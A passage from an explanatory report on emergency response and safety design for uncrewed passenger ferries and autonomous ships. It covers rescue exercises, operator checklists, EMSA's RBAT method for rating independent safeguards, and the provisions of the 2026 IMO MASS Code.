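| 3 | Counts people on camera and asks a passenger to check | Put on life vests; one of them counts heads | Set out, with time only for short spoken updates |
| 8 | Watches the battery temperature and the smoke on deck | Can call the operator and get an answer | A commander ashore studies the video and passes on what matters |
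| 15 | Confirms that the thrusters are off and says where to board | Gather at the gate the operator names | Need to see for themselves that the thrusters are off, and to open the gate from outside |
| 18 | Loses the data link | Finish boarding the rescue boat | Cut the power and attach a towline, using controls on the ferry |

The exercise did not test the long wait for firefighters. Costa and colleagues assumed that the operator had put the fire out remotely before they arrived, but on the real *Estelle* nobody can start the extinguishing system below deck from ashore. The participants also stressed that battery fires are hard to extinguish and give off toxic smoke. Passengers could spend a quarter of an hour on a small deck above a burning fire, so a future exercise should include a fire that the system fails to put out.

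The lost-control scenario was also easier than a real one might be. The operator could no longer steer but could still drop the anchor remotely, because the researchers had assumed that the anchor command would work. If the whole data link failed, the operator couldn't drop the anchor either. The Florø ferry would release its anchor automatically if it lost power. A ferry that lost its link but kept its power could hold its position by itself.

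### What passengers need to hear

Participants in the 2026 exercise agreed that passengers would expect direct contact with the ROC after an accident. On a ferry with no crew, passengers cannot see anyone reacting, so the operator suggested first telling them that somebody has noticed the emergency and help is on the way. A recording in several languages could do this within seconds. A live voice would then reassure passengers, and video of the operator might do so even better.

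Passengers may also have to do some of the crew's work. They could throw a lifebuoy, count heads or keep pointing at someone in the water so that rescuers know where to look. In the 2025 drills, a participant playing a passenger did this last task well, but Bram and colleagues doubted that a ferry company could rely on passengers to do it. Some passengers may not want the job. Göth and Jernå surveyed 103 people in *Smaller unmanned passenger ferries*, and 44 percent did not feel comfortable travelling on an uncrewed ferry.

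The head count is the task that most needs a backup. After a passenger went overboard in Australia, the national maritime regulator reminded owners that crews need training in head counts and in supervising passengers (AMSA's *Passenger behaviour results in overboard incident*). City ferries often have no passenger list. If nobody knows whether 23 or 24 people were on board, divers may have to search for someone who was never aboard. Cameras at the gates could count people on and off, and someone could check the count against the recording later.

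Two-way communication takes up the operator's time. During the exercise, the operator had to watch the ferry while following the marine radio, the rescue services and the passengers, and described this as "too many external links". If each of 24 passengers asked one question that took 30 seconds to answer, the answers would fill 12 of the 15 minutes before the rescue boat arrived. The operator proposed a shared safety centre to handle general questions for many ferries. Its staff would need to see the same incident display as the operator, or they might send passengers to the wrong end of the deck.

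Costa and colleagues found that the operator felt much calmer away from the ferry than when acting as captain in safety drills on board, and thought this could help with decisions. The operator also warned that an emergency could feel like a video game if the signals from the ferry were weak. The operator considered a view from above, with automatic tracking of people and objects in the water, a "must-have", and cameras only "nice-to-have". However, the 2025 drills give a reason to keep the cameras, because the ferry's laser scanner never detected the life vest, although the mariners said it can pick up birds and canoeists.

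### Controls for rescuers who do not know the ship

Firefighters who board a ship normally ask the crew how things work. On an uncrewed ferry, they would have to do some of the crew's work themselves, with instructions from the ROC. One firefighter said, "We are not mariners to a 100 percent," and added that some colleagues might not want to operate a computer screen, even with guidance.

The participants suggested a simple panel, perhaps with three buttons, that would be the same on every autonomous ferry. They also wanted physical controls for dropping the anchor, releasing a life raft, shutting the ventilation and starting the extinguishing system, which would work even when the data link did not. On land, firefighters can often use an electronic key to open a cabinet containing a building's fire plans and controls. A ferry could have a similar cabinet.

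The hull needs changes too. In the exercise, the firefighters had to jump onto a ledge to open the emergency gate. They asked for outside handles, rubber fenders all the way round and more than one way onto the deck. *Estelle* also looks much the same at both ends, so "the port side" may mean different things to a firefighter and an operator. Large markings at each end, such as "A" and "B", would avoid this problem.

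Locking the panel stops passengers from playing with it, but also from using it if the link fails before help arrives. It would be better to give passengers a call button, as on the Florø ferry, and an extinguisher control behind a breakable cover. The power and towing controls would stay locked until rescuers arrived.

One of the locked controls should be a thruster stop that rescuers can lock on the ferry and nobody can release from shore. In a 2025 drill, the operator had set the ferry to hold its position and forgot to press the emergency stop when walking from the bridge to the rescue gate. The software restarted the thrusters, which pushed the floating vest away. If a real person or a diver had been in the water, the thrusters could have caused a serious injury.

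Everyone involved also has to know who is in command. In the 2026 exercise, the operator remained captain after the firefighters boarded, and the firefighters followed instructions without taking responsibility for the ferry. They became responsible for the passengers as people stepped into the rescue boat. The participants could not settle where rescue ends and salvage begins, which matters to firefighters who are towing an empty ferry. An operator cannot act as captain without a data link, so the companies and the fire service should agree beforehand when command passes to the people on board.

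The Florø design gives more authority to the person on the scene. Thieme and colleagues divide the response into six steps and list what the ferry, the supervisor and the shore centre do in each step and what information they need. While the supervisor is on the way, the shore centre assesses the damage and talks to the passengers. Once aboard, the supervisor inspects the damage and steers the ferry with a portable joystick or tows it. The centre keeps monitoring the ferry and coordinating the emergency services. This arrangement solves much of the problem of rescuers who don't know the ship, but it takes two people to run one small ferry. Thieme and colleagues acknowledge that this is not commercially attractive unless the same staff can support several ferries.

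### The UK's generic checklists

In June 2025 the UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency published a pilot framework for training and certifying remote operators. According to its *Introduction to the Remote Operator Pilot Framework* (2025), the agency developed the framework with companies and universities, will review it every year and has not changed any existing rules. Trainees take a course of at least 40 hours, then spend at least 120 hours on watch at a working remote operations centre (ROC), spread over at least 15 days. A second 40-hour course qualifies them for management.

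An annex to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training Descriptor* (2025) contains 14 generic emergency checklists. Five cover trouble at the ROC, such as a fire or a medical emergency at the control desk, and nine cover trouble on an uncrewed vessel. They are guidance for training providers, and the agency forbids using them as the checklists for a particular ship or ROC in commercial service.

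The checklist for a fire on board has 24 actions, which fall into roughly six stages:

| Stage | What the operator does | What the interface has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm | Alerts the master and the engineers | Which ship is on fire |
| Find out what still works | Locates the fire; tests remote control, the data link and the engine | The burning compartment, the state of the link, and whether the ship has carried out a test command |
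| Call for help | Informs the coastguard and broadcasts a distress or safety message | The ship's position and a working radio |
| Contain the fire | Checks and operates the extinguishing systems; closes fire dampers; uses emergency stops and isolates equipment | Whether each system has discharged, each damper has closed and each circuit is dead |
| Make the ship safe | Watches the compartments and the traffic; puts the ship in a fallback state; steers to limit the fire's spread | Heat in each space, nearby vessels, the wind and the current mode |
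| Recover the ship | Works with vessels on the scene, assesses the damage and arranges recovery | What is damaged and where the helpers are |

The checklist is written for a well-equipped ship. The agency's list of equipment for training simulators includes fire detectors, thermal cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker, and remote controls for ventilation and firefighting. *Estelle*'s operator could not complete the containment stage from shore.

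The order also needs work before anyone uses the list on a real ship. Nine actions come before the first one involving the extinguishing system, so an operator who spent 15 seconds on each would reach it after two and a quarter minutes. The operator would then start the system before closing the dampers, which could let an extinguishing gas escape. "Operate emergency stops" comes before two instructions to manoeuvre the ship and doesn't specify which machinery to stop. An experienced operator would know what to do, but a tired one might cut the propulsion and lose steering.

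The checklist for a fire at the ROC is better organised because it branches. If the fire is out, the operator checks the equipment and decides whether to continue. If people have to leave, the operator steers the ship clear of danger, puts it in a fallback state and transfers control to a backup ROC. The checklist deserves attention because *Challenges and Opportunities in Remote Operations of Automated Passenger Ferries* (Park, Johnsen and colleagues, 2025) lists fires at the ROC and on the ferry among the critical scenarios identified in a workshop on a future ROC for *Estelle*.

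None of the nine vessel checklists has a step for passengers, because the agency wrote them for vessels with nobody on board. A ferry company would have to add steps for the first announcement, the head count and the choice between quay and rescue boat. The company would do well to keep one step from the checklist for a person in the water, in which the operator positions the vessel so that it will not endanger the person if the link or the controls fail.

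### Checklists for events that nobody foresaw

A checklist cannot cover the unforeseen hazards that BOAUT left to the remote operator, and an operator following the wrong one may stop looking for the real problem. Supporters usually reply that a checklist ensures the operator takes the first actions, which are much the same in many emergencies, and leaves the operator free to think about the cause.

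The man-overboard drills offer some support for the first half of this reply. *Estelle* had a written procedure, but an operator still forgot a step under pressure, so the thrusters restarted. The operators on board also began saying each action aloud to the person ashore, without being told to. They thought this helped them follow the procedure and gave the listener a chance to catch a missed step. A remote operator could likewise say each action aloud to a colleague who reads the checklist. But these are the opinions of a few mariners after three drills, and Bram and colleagues did not compare drills with and without a checklist.

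Other events in the same drills support the objection. The procedure for lifting someone out of the water required the operator to clip a sling to a pole and then push down hard to free it, which would briefly push the person under. Mariners had learned to attach only a few of the clips. "It works, but barely," one of them said. In another drill, somebody switched off the wrong pair of thrusters because the pairs were hard to tell apart on the controls, a problem that a checklist would not have fixed.

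The evidence for the second half of the reply is even weaker. The operator in the 2026 exercise thought that recorded messages and checklists for passengers would reduce the mental load at the start, but nobody measured whether they did, or whether the operator would have used the spare attention to find the cause.

Having no checklists would be worse. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a workshop on a prototype ROC interface for an autonomous ferry, which found that procedures and an emergency preparedness plan were missing. Without them, the operator has to improvise even the routine parts of a response.

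The UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* could do more to prepare operators for surprises. Trainees at the operational level must show that they follow the procedures designed for emergencies on the vessel, such as fire, flooding or loss of control. A trainee could do this without ever facing an emergency that has no procedure. Another criterion is that the operator "does not take action based on scanty information". Waiting for more information is sensible before flooding a compartment with gas, but an operator should warn passengers and call the rescue services on the first credible sign of fire.

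A ferry's first checklist could be short enough to work for almost any emergency:

1. Tell the passengers that somebody knows and is responding.
2. Check who has control and whether the ferry obeys a command.
3. Compare the time to the nearest quay with the time until help can arrive.
4. Call the rescue services, even if the cause is unknown.
5. Look for one thing that does not fit the apparent cause.

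Only the last line requires a diagnosis. The first four could start automatically when the ferry reaches an agreed status level, like those used in offshore work. The longer list for a fire or a flood would open once the operator had identified the problem.

Researchers could test this fairly cheaply in a simulator. Half the operators would get the short list, and all of them would face an event that no procedure covers. For instance, the ferry might start to lean because most of the passengers have crowded to one side to film something, while the screen indicates possible flooding. The researchers would time the first announcement and the call for help, as well as how long each operator took to look at the deck camera and ask people to move back.

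## EMSA's method for testing whether safeguards are independent

An operator who checks a flooding alarm against a deck camera assumes that the two are independent. If one computer handles both, a single crash can disable both. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables a system and the safeguard meant to catch its failure. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), an EU agency, commissioned a method for finding such weaknesses while a ship is still being designed. The classification society DNV developed it after two earlier studies for EMSA, called SAFEMASS.

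### What SAFEMASS found

*Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* has two parts (Øie, Norstein and colleagues, 2020; Øie, Norstein and Johnsrud, 2020). The first covers ships with small crews who leave the bridge empty for long periods, and the second covers three identical uncrewed ships that one navigator and one engineer supervise from shore. For each part, industry experts spent two days listing hazards. The researchers then built fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

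On the ships with small crews, a response could fail before anyone reached the bridge. If the designers had set a limit wrongly, no alarm would sound. The person on duty might be inside a tank, might not be carrying the portable alarm, or might stay away because the automation had always handled problems before. Someone who did reach the bridge would have to understand the situation quickly, perhaps from displays not designed for this.

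Øie and colleagues describe two opposite mistakes a person can make at that point. Someone with little practice may trust the automation more than their own skill and do nothing. Someone who distrusts the automation, or is confused about its mode, may override it while it is handling the situation correctly. The Watchkeeper crew did something similar when they cut the engine of a drone that was already climbing away.

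For the uncrewed ships, the main worry was that the software would miss an object. The software raises no alarm for an object it has not detected, and an operator watching three ships may not see the object either. The operator also relies largely on the same data as the ship's control system. Øie and colleagues conclude that an operator can reliably help with detection only if the display offers information that a person can interpret and the software cannot.

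The proposed safeguards are several independent kinds of object detector, a backup workstation in a different place, an extra operator on call, and a strict limit on how many ships one person may steer by hand at once. A critical event on one ship would also automatically send the others into a fallback state. That would free the operator to deal with the emergency, but it would also interrupt ships that have nothing wrong with them, possibly in a narrow channel. It would be safer for each ship to enter the fallback state only when it reaches a place where it can stop.

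### The arithmetic of a shared fault

As an illustration, suppose a collision-avoidance system makes a dangerous error on 1 voyage in 1,000, a separate check catches 95 percent of these errors, and every error the check misses causes an accident. In 100,000 voyages, there would be 100 errors and 5 accidents.

Now suppose that a fifth of the errors come from a fault that also disables the check. Those 20 errors all cause accidents. The check still works for the other 80 and misses 4 of them, so the total is 24. If *f* is the error rate, *c* the share that a working check catches and *s* the share of errors that also disable the check, the accident rate is:

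*f* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *c*)]

| Design | Accidents per 100,000 voyages |
|---|---|
| One check, no shared faults | 5 |
| One check, disabled by a fifth of errors | 24 |
| The same, but the check catches 99% | 20.8 |
| The same 95% check, disabled by a tenth of errors | 14.5 |
| Two 95% checks, both disabled by the same fifth | 20.2 |
| Two 95% checks, no shared faults | 0.25 |

When a fifth of the errors are shared, improving the check or adding a second one helps only a little, while halving the shared faults helps much more. Ordinary tests can easily miss this problem because feeding the system a false reading leaves the check in working order. Such tests measure the 95 percent figure but not the share of errors that affect both the system and the check.

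### Rating safeguards instead of probabilities

Nobody has a reliable figure for that fifth on a real ship, or even for the 1 in 1,000. Kvinnesland, Hoem and Parker (2024) report in *RBAT Part 3 Final Report* that experts judged probability estimates unsuitable for systematic failures. These are mistakes in requirements, software or maintenance planning that can be present from the start and stay hidden until particular circumstances expose them. The European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023), a draft proposal to the IMO, adds that duplicating a system does not prevent these failures because the copy contains the same mistake.

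The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) therefore rates how well a ship would cope after a failure. According to EMSA, it should help national authorities in the EU judge early designs by the same standard, because each flag state might otherwise interpret safety differently. The Commission wanted the method in the MASS Code. But an IMO working group agreed in June 2023 not to recommend any specific method (Faivre, 2026, *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code*).

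### From a function to an unsafe condition

*RBAT Method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2025) divides the method into 19 steps in five parts. An uncrewed ship entering a harbour at 5 knots can illustrate how the steps fit together. The ship's software merges radar, laser and camera data into one list of objects, which it uses to avoid collisions. A kayak does not show on the radar, and the software misclassifies its faint camera image as a wave. The operator's on-screen chart shows the same list, so the kayak is missing there too.

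In part 1, the team breaks the voyage down until each action has a single performer, either a person or a piece of software:

1. The mission is to carry cargo between two ports.
2. The phase is arrival in port.
3. The operation is manoeuvring in the harbour.
4. The function is navigation.
5. The action is detecting objects, and the merging software performs it.

The team also lists everything else the action depends on, such as the sensors and the power supply.

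In part 2, the team applies eight guidewords to each action, including "not provided", "too early/late" and "stops too soon". In the kayak example, detection is "not provided". The team also considers six types of cause: random hardware failures, systematic failures, systemic failures, operator failures, environmental conditions and deliberate acts. Missing the kayak is a systemic failure, in which every component works as designed but nobody specified what to do with a faint object among waves. Eight guidewords and six causes make 48 combinations for each function, so the team groups those that lead to the same result.

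It then rates exposure, meaning how often the ship meets the conditions that could turn the failure into an accident:

| Exposure | How often it occurs | Share of operating time |
|---|---|---|
| Low | At most once in 100 voyages | Under 1% |
| Medium | At most once in 10 voyages | 1 to 10% |
| High | More than once in 10 voyages | Over 10% |

The rating for severity assumes that no safeguard works, though it takes account of operating limits such as a maximum speed:

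| Severity | Harm to people |
|---|---|
| Negligible | One minor injury |
| Minor | One injury, or several minor ones |
| Significant | One serious injury, or several injuries |
| Severe | One death, or several serious injuries |
| Catastrophic | More than one death |

If kayaks are nearby for 5 percent of the time in the harbour, exposure is medium. One paddler's death would be severe. In an example from Kvinnesland and colleagues, a 5-knot speed limit reduces the severity of a collision with another ship to "significant", but a collision with a small craft remains "catastrophic". They point out that kayaks may therefore pose more remaining risk than other ships, even though the ship meets them less often.

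### Which layers count

Part 3 covers the safeguards. The team first notes whether the failed system can detect and recover from its own faults, then lists up to four mitigation layers outside it (now called "mitigation measures" in RBAT). A layer passes only if it suits the hazard, is available, still works after the failure, and is independent of both the failed system and the other layers. The MASS Code also requires independent layers, as the next section explains.

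To judge independence, the team looks for four kinds of connection. The examples apply them to the kayak:

| What two safeguards might share | Example |
|---|---|
| Components | The same dirty lens spoils the software's picture and the operator's |
| Surroundings | Fog blinds two separate cameras |
| Connections | Both cameras depend on one power supply |
| Design or requirements | Two detection programs learned from the same photographs, which include few kayaks |

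Suppose the designers propose four layers. The verdicts follow RBAT's rules but are not a published result:

| Proposed layer | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The operator sees the kayak on the chart display and stops the ship | Fails, because the display uses the list that omits the kayak |
| A radar collision alarm alerts the operator | Fails, because the kayak does not show on radar |
| The operator sees the kayak on unprocessed video from a separate camera | Passes, if the operator watches continuously |
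| A thermal camera with its own software and computer alerts the operator, and the ship stops if nobody responds | Passes, if its software does not share the main system's blind spots |

The number of layers that pass determines the rating for effectiveness:

| Layers that pass | With a useful self-check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moderate | Low |
| One | Medium | Moderate |
| Two | High | Medium |
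| Three | Very high | High |
| Four | Extremely high | Very high |

A self-check can detect a dead sensor, but not a kayak misclassified as a wave. The ship therefore rates "low" with only the chart display and the radar alarm. The unprocessed video raises the rating to "moderate", and the thermal camera raises it to "medium".

The result depends on how the team groups the causes. RBAT allows one scenario to cover both hardware failures and software mistakes. The self-check would count in that scenario, and each rating would be one level higher for the same ship. Analysing the misread kayak separately is safer.

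### One operator, two layers

One operator can be responsible for activating several layers, but the team may count only as many of them as the operator has independent ways of detecting the danger. Three stop buttons count as one layer if the operator would learn about the kayak from only one camera. If the thermal alarm would also alert the operator, they count as two. At most one layer in a scenario may rely on the operator comparing cameras, radar and charts and noticing a problem without being prompted.

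RBAT also distinguishes active supervision, in which the operator watches continuously, from passive supervision, in which the operator responds to alerts. Under passive supervision, the video layer no longer counts because no alert prompts the operator to look at it, and the ship's rating drops by a level. The same can happen if one operator watches two ships entering harbour at once. RBAT does not analyse several ships together, so the team has to make this adjustment itself. The owner could stagger the arrivals or add a layer that does not need constant attention.

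The rule guards against layers sharing a sensor but does much less about layers that depend on the same operator. A BOAUT participant dismissed an alert about kayaks because they thought the ship should recognise kayaks easily. An operator who thinks this way could ignore the thermal alarm and then not check the video. RBAT requires the team to ask whether the operator can notice the problem, understand it, decide and act in time, and to reject a layer if something is likely to prevent this. But a confident mistake is hard to predict from a design document. It is better for at least one layer to work without the operator, which is why the thermal camera in the example can stop the ship.

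### Software that supervises software

A software supervisor monitors another system and intervenes when that system goes wrong. To count as a layer, it must detect the error even if the main system raises no alarm, and it must be able to act without the failed equipment. If the two programs share a processor or memory, a fault in one can slow or corrupt the other, although some certified controllers can keep programs separate on the same hardware.

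Some supervisors can be simple. An emergency shutdown system in a factory measures pressure or temperature with its own sensors and stops the process when a reading passes a limit. It does not need to identify the cause. Similarly, a ship could have a separate depth sounder that triggers a stop in shallow water.

There is no such limit for a kayak. Kvinnesland and colleagues say that a supervisor able to catch every plausible but wrong output may need to be as advanced as the main system and to solve the problem in a different way. Having two teams write separate programs for different kinds of processor would protect against coding errors, but both programs would miss the kayak if both teams were told to ignore objects less than a metre high. The software that compares their results can also introduce a shared fault.

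Acting independently can be just as hard. Navigation software may detect that a ship is not turning as ordered, even though the thrusters report no fault. If it then orders the ship to hold position, it relies on the same thrusters. Cutting power to the thrusters removes that dependence but leaves the ship adrift, which may be acceptable in open water but disastrous in a strait.

### From ratings to a decision

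In part 4, the team combines exposure, severity and effectiveness to find the risk. The owner must reduce a high risk whatever the cost. The owner must reduce a medium risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that the cost of further measures would be out of proportion to the benefit. A low risk needs no action.

Kvinnesland and colleagues give the example of a ship that sails without a valid voyage plan and could run aground. They consider three layers:

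1. The navigation system turns or stops the ship on a warning from its grounding-avoidance system.
2. The operator notices the danger on the cameras, radar or chart and intervenes.
3. The electronic chart sounds a grounding alarm for the operator, and the ship holds its position if nobody responds.

Only the first two safeguards count, because the third could share a fault with the first. Their effectiveness is rated "high", but the risk is still medium. The ship that fails to notice the kayak has a lower effectiveness rating and could kill someone, so its risk is unlikely to be lower than medium.

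The method also allows a conventional calculation where someone can justify the numbers, as for a safeguard in frequent use. Suppose the ship in the earlier arithmetic makes 100 voyages a year and each accident kills one person. With 5 accidents per 100,000 voyages, it would have one every 200 years, which the conventional risk table would rate as medium risk. With 24, it would have one about every 42 years, which the table would rate as high, so the shared fault alone would make the design unacceptable.

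In part 5, the team records what has to change and what it has assumed. In the voyage-plan example, it assumes that errors cannot spread from the planning software to the navigation software. This assumption becomes a safety requirement, because the first layer may be worthless if errors can spread. For a medium risk, the team also compares the ship with a normally crewed one that suffers the same failure. In the kayak example, it compares the cameras with a lookout on the bridge.

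### Tests by DNV, and the limits of expert ratings

EMSA's *Testing of RBAT on specific cases of MASS concepts* (2022) describes trials on three hypothetical fleets: three uncrewed cargo ships, ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and three car ferries with a crewed bridge and remotely controlled machinery. DNV's own experts did the testing in workshops. They found that RBAT could identify the main challenges but needed changes to separate higher risks from lower ones. Judging whether safeguards were independent took a lot of further work.

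Hoem and Kvinnesland (2025) report in *RBAT Part 3 Method development* that the analysis of safeguards was also the hardest part in real projects. One change since the trials addresses the missed object in SAFEMASS. Teams used to specify for each scenario whether the failed system would raise an alarm, but now every layer has to work without an alarm from that system.

The trials show that the method's developers can use it, but not that another team would give the same ratings or that ships with better ratings have fewer accidents. EMSA could cheaply test whether teams agree by giving the same design to several that do not confer. Each layer is judged pass or fail, and each one that passes normally adds one level, whether it catches 60 percent of errors or 99 percent.

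In *Maritime Autonomy and Safety at Sea*, Rajabally and Wylie, engineers at the British consultancy BMT, welcome a method that works where nobody can reliably quantify likelihood. They also suggest combining it with standards such as IEC 61508, which sets out how to develop safety systems so that they fail less often. The European Commission thought applying the standard could be extremely cumbersome and require components that the maritime industry cannot get. That objection is fair for a whole navigation system, but much weaker for a small supervisor that only has to stop the ship.

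The ratings are least reliable for layers that depend on a person. When a team doubts that an operator would succeed, Kvinnesland and colleagues recommend a human reliability analysis, which examines the task step by step and can estimate the chance of an error. There is little data for such an estimate, and the takeover studies described earlier are too limited to provide it, so a team that assigns a 5 percent chance of failure to an operator at three in the morning is mostly guessing. The team should at least repeat the assessment without that layer to see whether the ship would still be acceptable.

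## What the 2026 IMO code for autonomous ships requires

An owner who has rated a ship's safeguards with RBAT must still persuade a national authority that they are good enough. The MASS Code, which the IMO adopted in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111), gives authorities a common basis for that decision. It addresses most of the problems in the earlier sections, including unclear control, floods of alarms and safeguards that share a fault. But it sets very few numbers, so owners and authorities have to agree on what phrases like "ample time" mean for each ship.

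### Scope and timetable

The Code applies to cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, and to the ROCs that operate them. In practice, these ships are of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), and make international voyages, according to IMarEST's *MASS Code*. The IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ships as far as practicable. An authority uses the Code where other rules are impracticable or insufficient for a ship's autonomous or remote functions.

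Few of the vessels described so far would qualify. The Code excludes naval ships such as the *McCain* and the *Manawanui*. *Estelle* would not qualify because it carries passengers, and Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly too small. *Marit* crosses a fjord between Norwegian ports, so Norway would have to choose to apply the Code to it.

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" throughout. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human* (2026) sets out the steps towards a binding version:

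| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | A working group starts on the framework for an "experience-building phase" |
| 2028 | The IMO drafts the binding code, using the results of that phase |
| By 1 July 2030 | The IMO expects to adopt it |
| 1 January 2032 | It enters into force |

In the experience-building phase, governments and companies report how the voluntary Code works in practice. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) gives 2032 as the earliest date for binding rules and notes that the IMO may have to revisit the timetable. The IMO can adopt the binding code before the phase is complete. If it agrees on the framework in December 2026 and starts drafting in 2028, it will have one to two years of organised data when drafting begins. gCaptain (2026) calls this a compressed timetable for an industry where regulatory change usually takes decades.

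The Code is goal-based, meaning it sets outcomes and leaves the choice of equipment to the designer. Part II contains principles for every autonomous ship. Part III has chapters on particular functions, such as navigation and fire safety, and an authority can waive chapters a ship does not need. Each chapter has a goal, functional requirements that serve it and, in most cases, "expected performances" that a ship can meet to satisfy a requirement.

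### One engine failure in three stages

Under the Code, each autonomous or remotely operated system has an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. The ship as a whole has an operational envelope. A system can therefore leave its domain while the ship stays inside its envelope.

Suppose the uncrewed container ship that lost its main engine in a narrow strait can still make 4 knots on a second motor, but that motor then fails too, and the anchor later drags. The table gives the main provisions for each stage, with their paragraph numbers.

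| Stage | What the ship must report | What the operator must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Degraded state** (8.3.3): the second motor keeps the ship inside its envelope | The equipment failure or lost backup (13.4.1) and its consequences (13.3) | Override the navigation system immediately (16.5); monitor the machinery and reduce the risk (18.2.4) |
| **Fallback state** (8.4): the second motor fails and the ship anchors | That it needs to enter the state, is entering it and remains in it (8.4.5, 13.4.1) | Drop the anchor remotely, unless the ship does so itself (23.2.5) |
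| **Contingency plan** (8.5): the anchor drags | That it is outside its envelope (18.2.4) | Take control until the emergency is over (13.4.3); get help from shore (11.2.4); deploy the towing gear remotely if nobody can do so quickly by other means (23.2.4) |

At the first stage, a message that reads only "main engine stopped" would not be enough, because the operator also needs to know how the failure affects the ship. A message such as "Second motor only: 4 knots, no backup" would come closer to meeting that need.

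The fallback response must be defined in advance, testable, and safe for people, other ships and the environment. If the risk assessment requires it, the ship must always have more than one independent fallback state. For example, in a strait with a cable on the seabed, the second state might be holding position for up to an hour with a battery-powered thruster.

The third stage shows a gap in the Code's examples of alerts, which include a ship that cannot enter a fallback state but not one that enters it and then fails to stay in it, as when an anchor drags. The list is open-ended, so a designer can and should add this alert. The designer must also decide how long the software may keep trying before it reports failure. If the ship will reach the shore in ten minutes and the software spends three of them trying to make the anchor hold, the operator has only seven left.

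The code uses these terms slightly inconsistently. Paragraph 9.6.2 describes a system that continues "at a reduced performance level" as being in a fallback state, but under paragraph 8.3.3 this would be a degraded state if the ship were still inside its envelope. The difference is small on paper but matters on an operator's screen, where "fallback" should mean that the ship has abandoned its normal voyage. Designers would therefore do better to follow paragraph 8.3.3.

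### Modes and their supervisors

Paragraph 8.6 requires the owner to describe each mode of operation and set the criteria and procedures for changing modes. The ship's certificate comes with a record that lists, for each phase of the voyage, who or what performs every function in every mode, who supervises it, and where they are. The four degrees of autonomy do not appear in the adopted text, although PortNews' *IMO MASS Code takes effect as autonomous shipping framework moves toward mandatory* (2026) describes the Code as covering them.

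A ship with five functions, three modes for each and two voyage phases would have a record of 30 lines. Operators can't search through 30 lines in an emergency, so the interface has to show which ones apply now. Paragraph 18.2.4 requires remote operators to know which systems they can control and where control currently lies. The Code has no equally explicit rule that the screen must name the supervisor, so an operator could see that software is steering and assume that a colleague is watching it.

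### Understanding and verifying the software

Under paragraph 8.7, the people responsible for the ship must be able to interpret the software's reports, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it. A human master remains responsible in every mode of operation and must have the means to intervene.

Paragraph 10.7 gives the software's designers matching duties. They must provide accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, and let operators verify the software's behaviour at any time. Operators must also be able to take over soon enough to minimise the risk, and receive confirmation of their commands where necessary. Such confirmation could have helped the crew of the Watchkeeper drone, who ordered an abort that was already under way and got no response that corrected their mistake.

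The provision on verification is weaker than it looks because it relies on "timely indicators of task status", which the software under test may produce itself. The map on the *Royal Majesty*'s console was such an indicator. It clearly and promptly showed the ship following its track when the ship was up to 17 miles off it. Software that had mistaken a kayak for a wave would likewise report a clear path. A designer could argue that a green "navigation normal" light meets paragraph 10.7, but an authority should accept it only if the operator also has information that the software has not processed.

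### Alerts from one ship or several

Chapter 13 extends the principles of Bridge Alert Management to every system the ship or the ROC depends on, including the engines. Until the IMO finishes its separate standard for engine-room alarms, designers have to apply these bridge principles to machinery, which marine engineers have warned against.

Several of the chapter's rules suit an ROC well:

- An alert must contain enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and choose an action.
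- Only the operator in charge of a task can acknowledge or silence its alerts. Other stations may display them, and all relevant stations show what that operator has done.
- A screen with alerts from several ships must sort them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to another station.
- An abnormal situation that concerns more than one ship counts as an alarm.
- The ROC must raise alerts about its own failures, such as a loss of power.

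The first rule addresses what went wrong when a BOAUT participant approved a damaged ship's route without realising that the ship would have trouble in a narrow strait. The fourth rule could reveal a common-cause failure in software that a whole fleet shares. If three ships each report a brief loss of satellite position, each report might deserve only a caution, but together they suggest jamming or a faulty update. An engineer who deals with the reports one by one may miss the connection, so the ROC's software should compare them.

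The Code does not correct the bridge rule that clears a system's alerts from the active list when contact with that system is lost. It requires operators to know the state of the data link, but has no rule for keeping a ship's last known alerts on the screen.

### Override and transfer

Paragraph 16.5 of the Code requires that a person be able to override the navigation system from any place where someone can control navigation. The override must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. The *Manawanui*'s levers would not have met this requirement, because they did not steer the ship while the autopilot was on. A "take control" button that worked in every mode probably would have.

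An override from shore is harder to make independent. If the command reaches the rudder through the navigation computer, a frozen computer will block it, so the radio equipment on board needs a separate path to the steering and the engine. The command also needs a working data link. Paragraph 17.2.5 requires the link to keep its capacity after any single failure, which in practice means at least two sets of equipment. Two satellite terminals on the same power supply would not be enough, and a jammer could disable both even if their power supplies were separate.

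For transfers of control, paragraph 18.2.5 requires that:

- stations and ships can exchange all the necessary information
- nobody can exercise control from two places at once
- both the ROC and the ship clearly show where control lies
- the ship remains under control throughout
- a transfer can still take place during a failure or emergency at the ROC.

The *McCain*'s system would have met part of this, because it gave the steering to one station at a time and a label showed which one. The label was small and neither sailor at the console noticed it in the emergency, but a surveyor looking for it under calm conditions might well have found it clear enough. A better test would be to transfer control without warning while the operator is busy and time how long the operator takes to notice.

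The Code requires time, resources and procedures so that a new master can understand the situation before assuming responsibility, though it does not explicitly require confirmation at both ends of a transfer. The requirement is sensible for a planned change of watch but may be impossible to meet when a fire forces everyone out of the ROC. Designers still need separate procedures for ordinary and emergency transfers.

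Paragraph 14.2.1 also requires the master to be on board whenever there are "crew or persons on board". Taken literally, this conflicts with the chapter on search and rescue, under which an uncrewed ship is expected to shelter people it has picked up and let them talk to an ROC, because a master ashore cannot join them at sea. The requirement is presumably meant for people who board for work or as part of the crew, but the binding version should make this clear.

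### Records

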